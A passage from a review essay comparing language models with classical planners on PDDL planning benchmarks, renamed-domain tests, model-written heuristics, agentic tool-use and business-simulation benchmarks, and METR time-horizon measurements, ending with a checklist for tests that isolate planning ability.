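Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 problems over Scorpion Maidu is too small to show which is better. Each problem was attempted only once, so chance affects the scores. When the researchers replaced the names in the problems with random strings, Gemini's score on Transport rose by four, though the strings probably didn't help. Random swings of three or four problems in every domain would typically move the total by about ten. The planners also have different strengths. Choosing the best of the three planners for each domain, with hindsight, would solve 253 problems, more than Gemini did. Choosing the better of Gemini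 and Scorpion Maidu in the same way would solve 279.

The Spanner domain shows how a model can beat a planner without much search. A worker walks down a one-way corridor to a gate with loose nuts, picking up spanners on the way. Each spanner can tighten only one nut, and a worker who arrives with too few can't go back. Taking every spanner is an obvious and safe strategy. But LAMA gets much of its guidance from a heuristic that ignores delete effects. Under that heuristic, a used spanner stays usable, so one is enough for all the nuts. LAMA solved 15 of the 45 problems, while GPT-5 and both Gemini 3 models solved all of them.

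Miconic also has an easy strategy, since the lift can take the passengers one at a time. But the problems had up to 470 passengers, and LAMA's longest plan ran to 1,438 actions, so the models may have failed mainly at writing everything out correctly. Rovers is the models' worst domain relative to the planners. Several vehicles must divide the work of collecting samples, taking pictures and sending back data, and Gemini solved fewer than half as many of these problems as LAMA.

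Other comparisons from 2026 disagree widely. In *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), GPT-5.2 solved all 48 Blocksworld problems and all 48 problems about robots moving balls between rooms, while Fast Downward solved 13 and 7 within five minutes per problem. The researchers had chosen problems that would be hard for the planners, and Fast Downward's performance depends heavily on its settings. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) tested direct planning in three domains, including Mystery Blocksworld. GPT-5.2's success rates ranged from 6.2% to 64.2%, and Claude 4.6's from 56.1% to 97.9%. Users could set how much GPT-5.2 reasoned before answering, so different settings might explain part of the gap between its results in the two studies.

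### When the names are random strings

Corrêa and colleagues also replaced every action, fact and object name with a random string. The planners' scores stay the same under this change, but every model that had solved any problems lost some:

| Model | Ordinary names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
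| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning traces show that it often worked out which well-known domain the strings disguised. For example, it identified Sokoban from the structure of its grid. It consistently recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, so the result may partly reflect what it had learned about them in training.

It never identified the other four domains, but it solved almost as many of their problems as it had with ordinary names. Its score fell from 44 to 40 on Childsnack, from 36 to 35 on Miconic, from 16 to 15 on Rovers and from 45 to 44 on Spanner. That left it with 134 of 180 problems solved, compared with 112 for LAMA, 129 for Scorpion Maidu and 142 for DecStar.

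Valmeekam and colleagues argued in 2023 that real reasoning should hold up when the names in a problem are changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro comes close to passing that test, which it could not do if it planned only by matching familiar words. GPT-5 fails the test, solving a quarter fewer problems once the names are changed. Familiar names evidently still help the models, though Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest, no longer depends on them.

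Recognition may still have helped Gemini in the four domains it identified. Its total there fell by seven problems, from 104 to 97, the same loss as in the other four. But GPT-5 fell from 73 to 43 in the domains that Gemini recognised and only from 132 to 109 in the others. Random names may therefore hurt performance more in those domains, and Gemini might have lost more there if it had not recognised them. A trace also can't prove that a model failed to recognise a domain, because models often leave out things that influence their answers.

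New names also leave the rules unchanged, so a model that has learned how lift problems work could apply that knowledge whatever the floors and passengers are called. The test therefore doesn't show how well Gemini would plan under rules it has never seen. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) describes training on ten planning domains and testing on two unseen ones. Performance was good in the familiar domains and poor in the new ones, where the plans mostly obeyed the rules but went in loops or wandered without reaching the goal. But the researchers suggest that ten domains may be too few to teach general planning and that larger models might do better, so the result is weak evidence about Gemini.

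Models can sometimes undo a disguise when prompted to translate the domain back into meaningful terms before planning. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026), this raised the success rate of OpenAI's o4-mini on one disguised domain from 60% to 98%. In 2024, giving GPT-4 a dictionary of the disguised terms had not been enough. Names chosen to mislead still caused steep drops in other reasoning models' performance, particularly in Blocksworld.

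### How much of the gain comes from the reasoning

Corrêa and colleagues attribute the jump from GPT-4.1's 20 problems to GPT-5's 205 largely to training for problems that require reasoning. That is plausible, but the models differ in too many ways to show how much the written steps contribute, as was the case with LLaMA and o1-preview. The prompt also asks for only the plan, so GPT-4.1 may have written no working, whereas GPT-5 reasons before it replies whatever the prompt says. GPT-4.1 can do far better when it writes out its steps, as its 92% on four-block problems showed.

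Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much longer traces when the names were random, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens. This fits the idea that it needed the extra steps, but models also write more on problems they fail.

The models used far more computing power than the planners. DeepSeek R1 needs over 1,000 GiB of GPU memory, while the planners often finished within seconds on one ordinary CPU core. Corrêa and colleagues say classical planners still have a decisive advantage when a plan must be as short as possible.

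### Poor scores on simpler questions

Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *ACPBench Hard*, reached a much less favourable verdict. They revised the study in February 2026 and still concluded that leading models have a long way to go before they can reason reliably about planning. Their test has 1,040 questions about 13 domains and covers eight skills that planners use. An answer that is only partly right scores nothing. These are the scores of one ordinary model, DeepSeek V3, and three reasoning models:

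| Question | DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek R1 | GPT OSS 120B | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List every action that is possible now | 21% | 5% | 0% | 44% |
| List everything that an action changes | 76% | 77% | 79% | 89% |
| Name a fact that can never become true | 32% | 24% | 68% | 66% |
| Name an action that can never become possible | 5% | 1% | 13% | 12% |
| Find the first impossible action in a plan | 56% | 53% | 70% | 26% |
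| Remove unnecessary actions from a plan | 65% | 52% | 5% | 46% |
| Name a fact that every plan must make true on the way | 12% | 20% | 49% | 56% |
| Name an action that brings the goal one step closer | 47% | 36% | 78% | 80% |

DeepSeek R1 was tested in both studies, and its results look contradictory. It could list the possible actions only 5% of the time, but it solved 157 of Corrêa and colleagues' problems, which required plans in which every action was possible.

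One reason is that listing every possible action requires more than writing a plan does. At the start of the three-block problem, two actions are possible: unstacking B from A and picking up C. A plan needs only the first, but a correct list must include both and nothing else. A model that judged each of eight candidate actions correctly 90% of the time would get the full list right only 43% of the time. The question about getting one step closer to the goal is also harder than ordinary planning, because only the first step of a shortest plan counts as correct, whereas a valid plan may take detours.

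The test conditions probably lowered the scores as well. Kokel and colleagues capped answers at 1,000 tokens, or 4,000 for the GPT OSS models. R1 did worse than its ordinary counterpart, V3, on six of the eight questions, possibly because the cap cut off its reasoning. The grading program also scored only the first answer in a model's output, so a model that gave one list and then settled on another could lose the point. Most prompts described the problems in English, and adding the PDDL version raised V3's average from 39% to 47%.

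When o1-preview failed to find the first impossible action, its answer was off by one in 86% of cases. Counting those answers as correct would raise its score from 26% to about 90%. This suggests the model had more trouble numbering the actions than understanding them, though a program that relied on the number would still fail.

The two studies mostly don't conflict, because they tested different skills under different limits and largely on different generations of models. The test by Kokel and colleagues included neither GPT-5 nor any Gemini model, so its conclusion about leading models was out of date by 2026. But its results point to a weakness that counting valid plans would miss. No model scored above 13% on naming an action that can never become possible, and nine of o1-preview's 16 correct answers only stated that no such action existed. In 2024, o1-preview had also been poor at recognising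 unsolvable Blocksworld problems. Giving Gemini 3.1 Pro these questions with a generous token limit would show whether newer models still have this weakness.

### Models that write part of the planner

A language model can also write code that helps a planner search. As in *Thought of Search*, the model writes code once per domain, and an ordinary program then solves each problem without calling the model.

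In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) had models write 25 Python heuristics for each domain. They tested these on training problems and used the best one in a greedy search, which always continues from the state with the lowest estimated distance to the goal. A bad heuristic can slow the search but can't make a plan invalid, because the search program applies only legal actions and checks whether the goal has been reached.

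DeepSeek R1's heuristics solved 373 of 720 competition problems. The best standard heuristic solved 324, and the best one learned from solved examples solved 371, even though both ran in a much faster C++ program. R1's 200 heuristics cost about $6 in total. The direct-planning study used the same eight domains and problems of similar size, so the results are roughly comparable. R1 solved 52% of problems by writing heuristics, compared with 44% in that study by writing the plans itself.

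In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025) asked language models to write a policy, a program that chooses the next action directly. If the program chooses an illegal action, the surrounding software replaces it with a random legal one. Policies written by R1 and two smaller Gemini models solved 563 of 900 problems, slightly more than LAMA's 557. They solved all 90 problems in each of six domains and none in Floortile or Sokoban. Using search in the domains where the policies had done badly in training raised the total to 630.

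Miconic was one of the six domains with a perfect score, so models weaker than Gemini 3.1 Pro could produce a complete strategy for lifts. This supports the view that Gemini's failures there came from having to write out hundreds of actions. In Rovers, the policies solved only 12 of 90 problems, which suggests the models had difficulty finding a good strategy. Some of the policies' plans in Transport were up to 100 times longer than LAMA's because they included actions that undid earlier ones.

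*GenePlan* (Murray, Dervovic and colleagues, 2026) reduced that problem by repeatedly revising model-written programs to make their plans shorter. These programs averaged 0.91 on a competition score that rewards short plans, compared with 0.93 for leading planners and 0.64 for chain-of-thought prompting.

Another way to improve the code is to show the model where the code fails. Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026), in *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*, asked Gemini 3.1 Pro for heuristics accurate enough that the planner would never need to backtrack. The planner uses hill climbing, moving to a state with a lower heuristic estimate until it reaches the goal, and it gets stuck if no such state exists.

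Suppose A is on B and C is on D, and the goal is to have A on D and C on B. Gemini's first Blocksworld heuristic counted two actions for each misplaced block, for an estimate of 4. If the planner unstacked C, the heuristic counted one action fewer but added 2 because A still covered C's destination, so the estimate rose to 5. Unstacking A first also raised it to 5, and with no other moves available, the planner was stuck. The researchers' software sent this case back to Gemini. The corrected heuristic adds the 2 at the start, when the blocks already obstruct each other, so the estimate begins at 6 and falls to 5 after either move.

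Gemini needed an average of 3.4 attempts per domain. Its heuristics solved about 623 of 900 problems with a five-minute limit, compared with 573 when it wrote 25 heuristics per domain and the researchers kept the best. In 2,700 runs, the planner got stuck once, and in all other failures it ran out of time.

None of these methods guarantees a shortest plan. *LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, October 2026) provides that guarantee using a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model writes a heuristic for A* and a proof that the heuristic is admissible, meaning that it never overestimates the remaining distance to the goal. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step without relying on the model.

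The Miconic heuristic is simple enough to check by hand. If *W* passengers are waiting, *R* are in the lift, and the lift still has to visit *F* floors other than its current one, the estimate is

*h* = 2*W* + *R* + *F*

Each waiting passenger has to board and leave, each passenger in the lift has to leave, and each floor the lift still has to visit takes at least one move. With the lift at floor 1, two people waiting at floor 3 to go to floor 5, and one person in the lift also going to floor 5, the estimate *h* is 4 + 1 + 2 = 7, which is also the length of the shortest plan. The general proof is that no action can lower *h* by more than one and *h* is zero at the goal, so every plan needs at least *h* actions.

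LeanPlan found optimal plans for 281 of 900 competition problems within five minutes each, compared with 221 for Scorpion, a leading optimal planner. Much of its lead came from the Spanner domain. Without Spanner, LeanPlan would lead by 209 to 191. Scorpion did better in four of the ten domains. Developing a heuristic and its proof took about 70 minutes and cost $17.30 per domain on average.

The researchers also invented three domains that were not public before the experiment. LeanPlan solved 67 of the 270 problems in these domains and Scorpion solved 51, although LeanPlan's assumptions in one domain excluded three of the test problems. GPT-5.6 Sol can't have remembered published heuristics for these domains, so the result is better evidence that it can handle unfamiliar rules than any test that only changes names. It shows that the model can analyse a new domain and write useful code for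 it, but an ordinary search program still had to find the plans.

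## Why long plans are hard to test in text: from travel itineraries to simulated companies, 2024 to 2026

The tests that compared models with classical planners gave every model a complete PDDL description and used VAL to check its answer. People who want a travel itinerary or a business plan rarely have such a description. Since 2024, researchers have built tests that look more like ordinary work, but each lacks some of the precision that makes a Blocksworld result easy to interpret.

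### What a text-only problem really tests

A person with real blocks can look at the table at any moment, but a model working from text has only the description, which must therefore include every fact and rule that matters. Test writers can easily leave one out. In a puzzle about loading crates into a van, for example, most people will assume that the driver can take a crate out again. If the test writer assumes the opposite without saying so, some sensible answers will be marked wrong. Writing the puzzle in PDDL removes the ambiguity, but the score then depends partly on how well the model reads PDDL.

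The description can also reveal too much. A model can infer some of the rules from ordinary names, and may recognise a familiar domain even when random strings replace them, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did. If the problems are newly generated, the model can't recall a published answer, but it can still recall the usual strategy for that kind of puzzle. Problems with long answers also test whether a model can stay accurate throughout a long output, and sometimes whether the answer fits within the output limit, as in the Tower of Hanoi dispute.

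Longer plans don't necessarily need more foresight. In one invented task, a room contains 200 numbered envelopes, each holding a slip with the number of the next one to open. The player starts at envelope 1 and must reach the one marked "end", which takes 200 steps. The horizon is long because every step depends on the one before, but the player never has to decide anything.

In the other task, a van must carry exactly three crates with a total weight of 100 kg, and nobody can unload a crate once it is in. The crates weigh 16, 23, 28, 37, 42 and 49 kg. The plan has only three actions. Of the 20 possible sets of three crates, only 23, 28 and 49 add up to 100. Loading the 42 kg crate first is allowed and looks harmless, but it makes the task impossible. The only way to find this out in advance is to work through the remaining choices.

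A model that misreads one slip in a thousand finishes the envelope hunt 82% of the time without any planning, while a model that loads crates at random succeeds 5% of the time. The crate task is therefore the better test of planning, even though it has fewer steps.

### Itineraries that a program can check

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *TravelPlanner*, in which a model must plan a trip of several days from a large database of flights, hotels, restaurants and attractions. A program checks the itinerary against the traveller's requirements, such as the budget, and against common-sense rules, such as not eating at the same restaurant twice. The plan passes only if it meets every condition. GPT-4 passed 0.6% of the time when it had to look up the information itself. GPT-4-Turbo passed only 4.4% of the time even when the researchers supplied the information in advance, so looking things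 up was not the only difficulty.

These scores are low partly because the marking is all-or-nothing. A model that met each of ten conditions 80% of the time, independently, would pass on about 11% of trips. The common-sense rules are also debatable, since many travellers would return to a good restaurant.

*NATURAL PLAN* (Zheng, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) removed the lookups. Its prompts contain all the information needed for three kinds of task: ordering the cities on a trip, meeting friends around a city, and finding a time for a meeting. GPT-4 solved 31.1% of the trip tasks and Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 34.8%, but no model reached 5% on trips with ten cities.

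The trips test the ability to choose between options better than most Blocksworld problems do. Only some pairs of cities have direct flights, so a route that starts well can later leave the traveller with no flight to a remaining city. Ten cities can be visited in 3,628,800 orders. An ordinary program can go through them all in seconds, but there is no simple rule for picking the next city. The grading is cruder than VAL's because it compares the itinerary with a stored answer, which is fair only when no other itinerary meets the conditions.

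Neither test is difficult any longer for a system that includes a checker. In *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking*, Lee, Fischer and colleagues (2025) reported solving more than 98% of the problems they tried from both sets with Gemini 1.5 models. The model wrote many draft plans, a program found their faults, and the model then combined and revised the better drafts. The score therefore measures the model and the checker together, as it did for GPT-4 and VAL on Blocksworld.

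### A search among 1,665 tools

TravelPlanner had only a handful of ways to look things up. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) made finding the right tool part of the problem. An agent, meaning a language model that acts through software in a loop, answers questions about a simulated retailer. 1,665 tools are available, such as one that returns the stock level for a given product and store, but the agent can't see the full list. It has up to 100 turns, and on each it can search for tools, call one it has found, or give its final answer.

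Each of the 327 tasks gives some starting information and requires at least five tool calls. The researchers used code to work out the possible routes to each answer, so they know every task has a solution. An agent may take any of these routes. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 77.1% of the tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 63.1% and GPT-5.4 51.9%. The smallest models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, solved none.

The researchers then disabled some of the tools on these routes, always leaving at least one route open. Some replacement tools returned an error message, while others did a related but different job or silently returned nonsense, such as a refund status of "tuna". GPT-5.4's score fell to about 30% when only one route was left, and to 11.4% when that route was the longest one. Silent failures hurt performance the most, because the agent got no signal that it needed a new plan.

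Because Liu and colleagues knew the routes, they could count a tool call as progress if it produced a new value that some route needed. In 72.4% of GPT-5.4's failures, the model made some progress, then made an unhelpful call and never made progress again. Across the models they examined, the agent had already found a useful tool before 78% of the unhelpful calls in failed runs. The agents often chose badly among tools they had already seen, usually favouring recent ones, so poor searching can't be the whole explanation.

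The planning problem in this retail task is easy, even though the failure looks like one of planning. Let *D* be the set of kinds of information the agent has. A tool *t* can run when in(*t*) ⊆ *D*, and afterwards the agent has *D* ∪ out(*t*). This makes each tool a PDDL action without delete effects. No call destroys information, so a bad call wastes a turn but can't create a dead end.

A short program could therefore look for tools that it can already use, call any that return something new, and repeat until it finds the answer. There are only 56 kinds of information, so it would need fewer than 56 useful calls. It might still run out of turns, since searches use them too, and it would need a way to reject nonsense values. The main results include only language models, but they should include such a program for comparison. If it matched Gemini's 77%, the test would mostly measure persistence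 and careful tool use.

### A year of running a company

Business decisions have no single right answer to look up, and the harm from a bad one may not appear for months. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) puts models in charge of a simulated startup for a year. The company begins with $200,000, eight employees and six clients, and the model can't hire or fire anyone. The model chooses jobs from a market, assigns employees to them and moves the clock forward. It earns money by finishing jobs before their deadlines, and it pays salaries every month.

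Several rules make early choices matter later. Finishing jobs for one client builds that client's trust, which can halve the work on its future jobs, but slightly reduces trust with the others. Every finished job also raises the pay of each employee who worked on it by 1%. About a third of the clients offer good money, but once the agent accepts a job from them, the work at least triples and the deadline becomes almost impossible to meet. A missed deadline costs 35% of the advertised payment.

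The software removes everything but the last 20 turns from the conversation. The agent can write notes in a scratchpad, which stays in its prompt all year. He and colleagues ran 12 models three times each. Five of them made a profit on average, and three ended with more than a million dollars. These are six of the 12:

| Model | Average final funds | Bankruptcies in three runs | Notes written per 100 turns |
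|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $1.27 million | 0 | 5.6 |
| GLM-5 | $1.21 million | 0 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | over $1 million | 0 | 10.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $394,000 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $103,000 | 2 | 4.6 |
| Grok 4.20 | $14,000 | 2 | 0.4 |

The researchers attribute 47% of the bankruptcies to a failure to spot the bad clients. Half of the models accepted these clients' jobs more often than they would have by choosing from the market at random. Others recognised a problem but did not act on it. Grok wrote that it had a month of money left and should avoid a certain client. With six days left, it took a job from another client whose jobs had never succeeded.

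He and colleagues call scratchpad use the strongest predictor of success, but Sonnet wrote notes more often than GLM-5 and went bankrupt twice. Sonnet's notes were sensible, but it did not always follow them. On turn 7 of one run, it wrote down a rule to take one job at a time and a correct formula for whether the company could finish a job in time. On turn 8, it accepted four jobs without inspecting any of them.

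The researchers describe this as a gap between reasoning and execution, but the prompt may be partly responsible. It told every model to "Run multiple tasks concurrently when possible", although this gains little because employees on two jobs work at half speed on each. Sonnet averaged about seven jobs at once, while no other model averaged more than 2.5, so it may have been following a bad instruction more faithfully than the others.

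Gemini 3.1 Pro's failure is the most surprising. It had solved more planning problems than any of the classical planners and came top in PlanBench-XL, but here it went bankrupt in two runs out of three and wrote almost no notes. A model that can plan for hundreds of passengers in a lift can probably work out that it should drop a client who never pays. More likely, it did not keep or look up the information it needed, which is a serious fault in an agent but different from being unable to plan.

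A simple fixed policy might do very well in this game. He and colleagues included one as a baseline, which always takes the best-paid job and puts everyone on it. This is a weak baseline because the bad clients pay well and the policy never learns to avoid them. Gemini 3 Flash came close to following a fixed policy too. It repeated the same four commands every turn, accepted 12 bad jobs in a run and failed all of them, but still nearly doubled its money on average.

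A better policy would take one job at a time, assign the people who are good at it, and stop working for any client after two failures. It wouldn't need the scratchpad, because one of the game's commands lists every client's successes and failures. If a 20-line program could make a million dollars this way, the best models' results would show that they had discovered the policy, which is worth knowing, but not that they had planned far ahead.

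The final balance is an exact number, and the simulation has no randomness once it starts. But nobody has worked out the most money a company could make, so $1.27 million could be close to the maximum or far from it. VAL can identify the first bad action in a plan, but a low balance in December could be due to any of several hundred decisions.

Three runs are also too few to rank models with similar scores. One of Opus's runs ended with $750,000, so the other two averaged about $1.53 million. With a spread that wide, its $60,000 lead over GLM-5 is not evidence that it is the better model. The difference between either of them and Grok is much more likely to be real.

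### Task length in human hours

Another approach is to measure a task by how long it takes a person instead of how many steps it has. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. Chen and colleagues call this measure autonomy time.

METR hires skilled professionals to attempt its tasks, which mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, and for the rest METR relies on estimates. It then gives each model six attempts at every task and fits a curve to the results. If *p* is the chance of success, *t* the human time and *h* the horizon, the curve has the form

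*p* / (1 − *p*) = (*h* / *t*)^*b*

The left side is the odds of success. When *t* equals *h*, the odds are even, so *h* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The number *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *b* is 1, doubling a task's length halves the odds, so a model with a two-hour horizon would complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour ones.

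GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but its results varied widely between tasks of similar length. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. A January 2026 note from METR reported faster growth, about sixfold in the nine months after that paper, or a doubling every three and a half months. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were still growing quickly but becoming harder to measure. METR had considered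 estimates above 16 hours unreliable on its previous set of tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the November update added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones.

The trend in time horizons is more trustworthy than any single horizon. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. More attempts at the same tasks would not have narrowed that interval much, because the set contained few very long tasks and the human times for many of those were guesses. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), recalculated the figures with the uncertainty in human times included, and the doubling time never changed by more than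 10%. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. A ten-hour horizon could then be anything from about 4 to 23 hours.

Equal proportional increases in the time tasks take humans may also add different amounts of difficulty for a model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), a statistical analysis of 228 tasks and 26 models, found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, but that difficulty rose steadily above that range. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

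The time horizon is still a reasonable measure of useful work, and it is far more informative than a Blocksworld score for someone deciding what to delegate. But a task can take a person all day for many reasons, including unfamiliar code to read, facts to look up, or a lot of typing. Models do some of this almost instantly. They may succeed at an eight-hour task because they already know what a person would spend six hours finding out.

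The measure also depends on abilities other than planning. The January 2026 note from METR reports that horizons on visual computer tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks, partly because the models were bad at interpreting what was on the screen. The difference therefore doesn't show that the models were that much worse at planning visual tasks.

METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals another problem. The steps depend on one another and require some planning. But the debugger learns what to do next from the system's response, whereas a Blocksworld planner has to commit to the whole sequence before moving a block.

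Most of the tasks have answers that a program can check. The results may overstate the models' ability, because developers train them on that kind of problem. In the November update, METR also included tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR had models design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of them useful. Deciding what is worth measuring is closer to what people usually mean by long-term planning than fixing software is, but no automatic checker like VAL exists for it.

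### The model and the software around it

All of these agents work inside other software, usually called a harness or scaffold, which runs the loop, supplies the tools and controls what stays in the prompt. Chen and colleagues, whose survey distinguished long horizons from long memory, argue that the harness often sets the limit on how long a task an agent can finish. They also list how to divide credit between model and harness as one of the field's main unsolved measurement problems.

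When the *YC-Bench* harness kept 30 turns of conversation instead of 20, GPT-5.4 Mini made 123% more money and Gemini 3 Flash made 27% more. GPT-5.4 did worse because it issued fewer commands per turn and finished less than half as many jobs. No single setting was best for every model, so the choice of 20 turns affects the ranking.

Zheng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OneDayAgent*, varied both parts. Their agent handles everyday requests, such as researching a subject and producing a slide deck, and another language model scores the result from 0 to 1. They tested two additions to the harness with one model, GLM-5.2, on 104 tasks:

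| Harness | Score | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Neither addition | 0.771 | 28 minutes |
| Splits the request into smaller tasks | 0.804 | 38 minutes |
| Checks and repairs the final result | 0.804 | 30 minutes |
| Both | 0.821 | 54 minutes |

With the full harness, scores ranged from 0.613 to 0.821 across five models, so the choice of model made about four times as much difference as the two additions. That seems to contradict Chen and colleagues, but the experiment did not test the effect of the memory system, the most important part of the harness. Zheng and colleagues left it on throughout because without it the agent lost track of its work or ran out of context and could not finish the tasks. They also compared models of very different sizes, which makes the effect of the model look larger.

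Splitting a request into smaller tasks is a form of planning, and here the harness determined when the model did it. An explicit planning stage raised GLM-5.2's score by about three points on these tasks, but the result doesn't show how much the model planned without one. Larger harnesses control more decisions of this kind.

METR handles the problem by testing harnesses on a small set of practice tasks and choosing a suitable one for each new model. This is a sensible way to find out what a model can accomplish, but it means that two time horizons may differ because of the harness, the model or both.

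### A checklist for isolating planning

A test that could tell planning apart from memory, reading, stamina and good software would need most of the following:

1. Invent new rules as well as new names.
2. State every rule and starting fact, then check that the model has understood them. Before it plans, have it list the current state and say whether a few given actions are possible.
3. Vary length and foresight separately. Keep the plan at ten actions while increasing the number of legal moves that ruin it later, then keep the traps fixed and lengthen the plan.
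4. Give the model a correct plan and have it track the state to the end. If it fails here as often as it does when planning for itself, the difficulty is in execution.
5. Run a random policy, a greedy policy and the best short rule that a programmer can write in an afternoon. Report their scores beside the models', and set aside the problems that they solve.
6. Accept every valid plan, using a sound verifier, and record where each failed plan first goes wrong. Include unsolvable problems only if they are labelled as such in the scoring, with credit for recognising them.
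7. Make sure that the complete answer fits comfortably within the output limit, and count cut-off answers separately from wrong ones.
8. Give every model the same tools, memory and instructions, then change these one at a time. Run the same model with written reasoning on and off where its developer allows it.
9. Use enough problems. With 45 problems and a success rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 15 points either way, and getting it down to five takes about 400. In a long simulation, where each run is expensive, report every run and not just the average.
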